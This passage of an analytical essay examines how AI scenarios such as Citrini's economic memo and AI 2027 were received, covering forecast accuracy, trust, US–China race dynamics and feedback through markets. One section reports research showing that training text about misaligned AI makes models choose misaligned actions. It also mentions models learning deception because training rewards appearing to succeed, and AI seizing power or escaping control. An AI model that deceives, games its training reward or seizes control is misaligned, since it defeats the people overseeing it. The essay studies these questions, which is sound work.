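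The main disagreement is about spending. Suppose AI moves $100 billion from wages to profits. If workers would have spent 90 percent of it and shareholders spend 40 percent, consumption falls by $50 billion. Citadel Securities replies that companies invest the rest of the profits, governments tax them, and lower prices let other households buy more. If measured output rises, some form of spending must rise with it. The memo's example is a company that cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total spending falls from $105 million to $90 million even as AI suppliers prosper. One company can do this, but across the whole economy the missing $15 million has to go somewhere, and the memo's loop works only if both investors and governments leave much of it idle.

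Krugman also thinks the crash doesn't follow. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. The one way he sees AI causing a recession is if the losers have so much debt that they must cut their spending far more than the winners increase theirs, but he finds no evidence of that. Citrini includes mortgages and loans to software companies in its scenario to try to meet this condition. A middle outcome is also possible, in which workers lose a great deal without a crash. Lichtenberg reports that some commentators pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in industrial Britain when output per person grew but wages stagnated.

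So the essay did some of what an exploratory scenario should do. Economists who disagreed with it had to say which step fails and why, and in doing so they identified things to watch, such as household debt and what companies do with their profits. The essay also prompted a calmer alternative, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (Bloch, 2026), which copies the format down to the fictional date but opens with unemployment at 3.1 percent. It is meant to prepare readers for the possibility that abundant intelligence brings abundance.

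### How readers took *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* team had less success getting people to write alternative scenarios, although it offered money for them. Lifland told AXRP that he was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario, especially given how much attention it received. That attention was at about the 90th percentile of what the team had expected. Most of it was positive, and some people who thought the story was wrong still considered it worth reading.

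He attributes readers' fixation on the date partly to the title. The team hadn't expected so many people to focus on when AGI would arrive, and some were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the team's median. Yet he thinks many readers moved in the right direction, toward accepting that it could happen quickly. A title without a year would have avoided the confusion, but it might not have conveyed that the danger could be close.

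Labels failed here much as Citrini's did. When the team published a later forecasting model, the front page showed results based on Lifland's estimates, with his name beside the graphs. Journalists still attributed the results to Kokotajlo, because he is better known. The team solved this by displaying Kokotajlo's numbers, which is easier than persuading readers to read a caption.

The precise numbers also attracted useful criticism. Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found problems in the team's model of arrival dates, and the team changed the model in response. Lifland accepts some of those objections but rejects titotal's broader view that this kind of work has little value. He also thinks that people who come to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably have a clearer picture of how things could go wrong than those who come by other routes. This is his impression, though, and people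 who know one scenario well may overlook other parts of the problem.

### What a missed date costs

In February 2026, the team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the story's pace. At that rate, the superintelligence the story places in December 2027 would arrive around May 2029. The team's August estimate of the pace was higher, and by November it judged that AI was speeding up AI research ahead of the story's schedule. The measures differ, so progress can be behind the scenario on some and ahead on others. A newspaper article in January about a delayed apocalypse would have been out of date by winter.

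No study appears to have measured whether the dates reduced trust in the writers. Specialists still pay attention, since Mowshowitz and Tadepalli both responded at length to the November forecast. The public may be less patient, and the best evidence comes from weather warnings. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) found that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

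Including probabilities in warnings seems to help people make better decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had people decide whether to treat roads against ice. False alarms reduced trust somewhat, but people made better decisions when the forecast included the chance of freezing. The comparison with AGI scenarios is loose, because the participants saw many forecasts and soon learned how each one turned out, whereas AGI will arrive at most once.

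Misreading the title could greatly reduce a reader's confidence in the team. Suppose she starts out thinking the team and a sceptic are equally likely to be the better guide, and the sceptic gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving in 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI and she knows the team gave that year only 14 percent, her confidence in the team should fall from 50 to about 46 percent. If she believes the team gave it 90 percent, her confidence should fall to about 9 percent. Almost all of that larger drop comes from the misunderstanding, much of which the writers can prevent years before the date arrives.

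### Did it encourage a race with China?

Some critics worry that *AI 2027* works as an argument for racing. In the story, China steals an American system and stays only months behind, which makes any American pause look dangerous. The race kills everyone in one ending, but a politician could believe that China is close behind and still dismiss that outcome. Even in the ending where the United States slows down, it keeps its lead.

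In May 2025, JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read the scenario. Asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The story's characters face the same dilemma, though Vance did not conclude that racing would be fatal. American officials had worried about Chinese AI for years before the scenario came out, so his answer doesn't show that the story gave him the idea.

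A simple game shows how such a story could be self-fulfilling. Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets 10. A government that slows down alone gets 0, and one that races gets 5 whatever the other does. Slowing down is therefore the better choice only if a government thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to slow down too. If both governments put that chance at 60 percent, both slow down. If a vivid story about an untrustworthy rival lowers each estimate to 45 percent, both race and get 5 instead of 10, and each takes the other's racing as proof that the story was right.

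The same story can also make governments more likely to slow down. If it convinces both governments that the winner of a race would probably lose control of its own AI, the value of racing might fall from 5 to 2. A government would then slow down as long as it saw more than a 20 percent chance that its rival would too, so a 45 percent chance would be more than enough. *AI 2027* contains both lessons. Its effect on a government depends on which one officials remember, which nobody has tested.

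Governments have overestimated their rivals before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but by then the United States had expanded its own programme. A writer who depicts a rival as close behind should therefore say how strong the evidence is, since the rival's position may influence policy more than the scenario's ending does.

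A published scenario can also influence events through markets. In Citrini Research's memo, falling share prices lead boards to cut staff and buy AI, which makes the next round of cuts possible. If the memo itself lowered real share prices, it gave real boards slightly more reason to do the same. Van Geelen noted in the podcast that companies may cut jobs because AI has improved or because investors reward job cuts. A one-day fall is unlikely to change a company's hiring plans, but a year of such stories might.

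### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes stories about AI that lies and seizes power. A model that learns from these stories how an AI behaves might behave the same way. If so, writers who warn about misaligned AI would be helping to produce it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI had a larger effect, reducing the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. Further training of the kind used to turn a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them.

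The experiment shows that the mechanism is real, but it is weak evidence about the effect of any single scenario. The researchers gave their models far more of these documents than an ordinary training set contains. If all published AI scenarios came to a million words, they would make up a ten-millionth of a training set of 10 trillion words. Novels, films and news reports about dangerous AI are much more plentiful and existed long before *AI 2027*. A widely read scenario also prompts reviews, summaries and arguments, which increase its share of the training data, but that share is still tiny.

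Stories of AIs behaving well may also be able to undo the harm. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training older Claude models on such stories reduced their misbehaviour. So did training them on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on examples of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Anthropic chose this material to improve the models' behaviour, so the results don't show what effect the optimistic stories already on the internet have.

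The AI Futures Project published a post titled *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, and there is a good practical case for that position. The few companies that train the most capable models can filter out stories about treacherous AI or add better ones, while the public has no such protection if writers stop describing the danger. Silence also wouldn't help if models learn to deceive for another reason, such as training that rewards them for appearing to succeed. The case is weaker if companies don't filter. It is also weaker if a capable model can work out the same ideas from history books and crime novels, though the scenarios would not then have been the main cause.

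### Warnings that prevent what they depict

A story can also make its own events less likely. In 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the effects of a nuclear war on towns in Kansas and Missouri. President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country had to do all it could to keep a deterrent and prevent nuclear war. Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles.

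The film may have contributed to that treaty, but the diary can't prove it. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader. His entry matters for AI scenarios because it shows that one frightening story can strengthen both the wish to arm and the wish to negotiate in the same reader.

Warnings are more likely to help when they suggest something to do. In Citrini's memo, Congress debates payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computing, but too late and along party lines. On *Odd Lots*, van Geelen made a more modest request. He argued that governments can't forecast technology accurately but can decide what to monitor, and he thought the available data on white-collar work were poor. If a statistics agency began publishing monthly figures on office jobs, broken down by how much of the work AI can do, officials would get earlier notice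 of the crisis he describes, and would see just as clearly if it wasn't coming.
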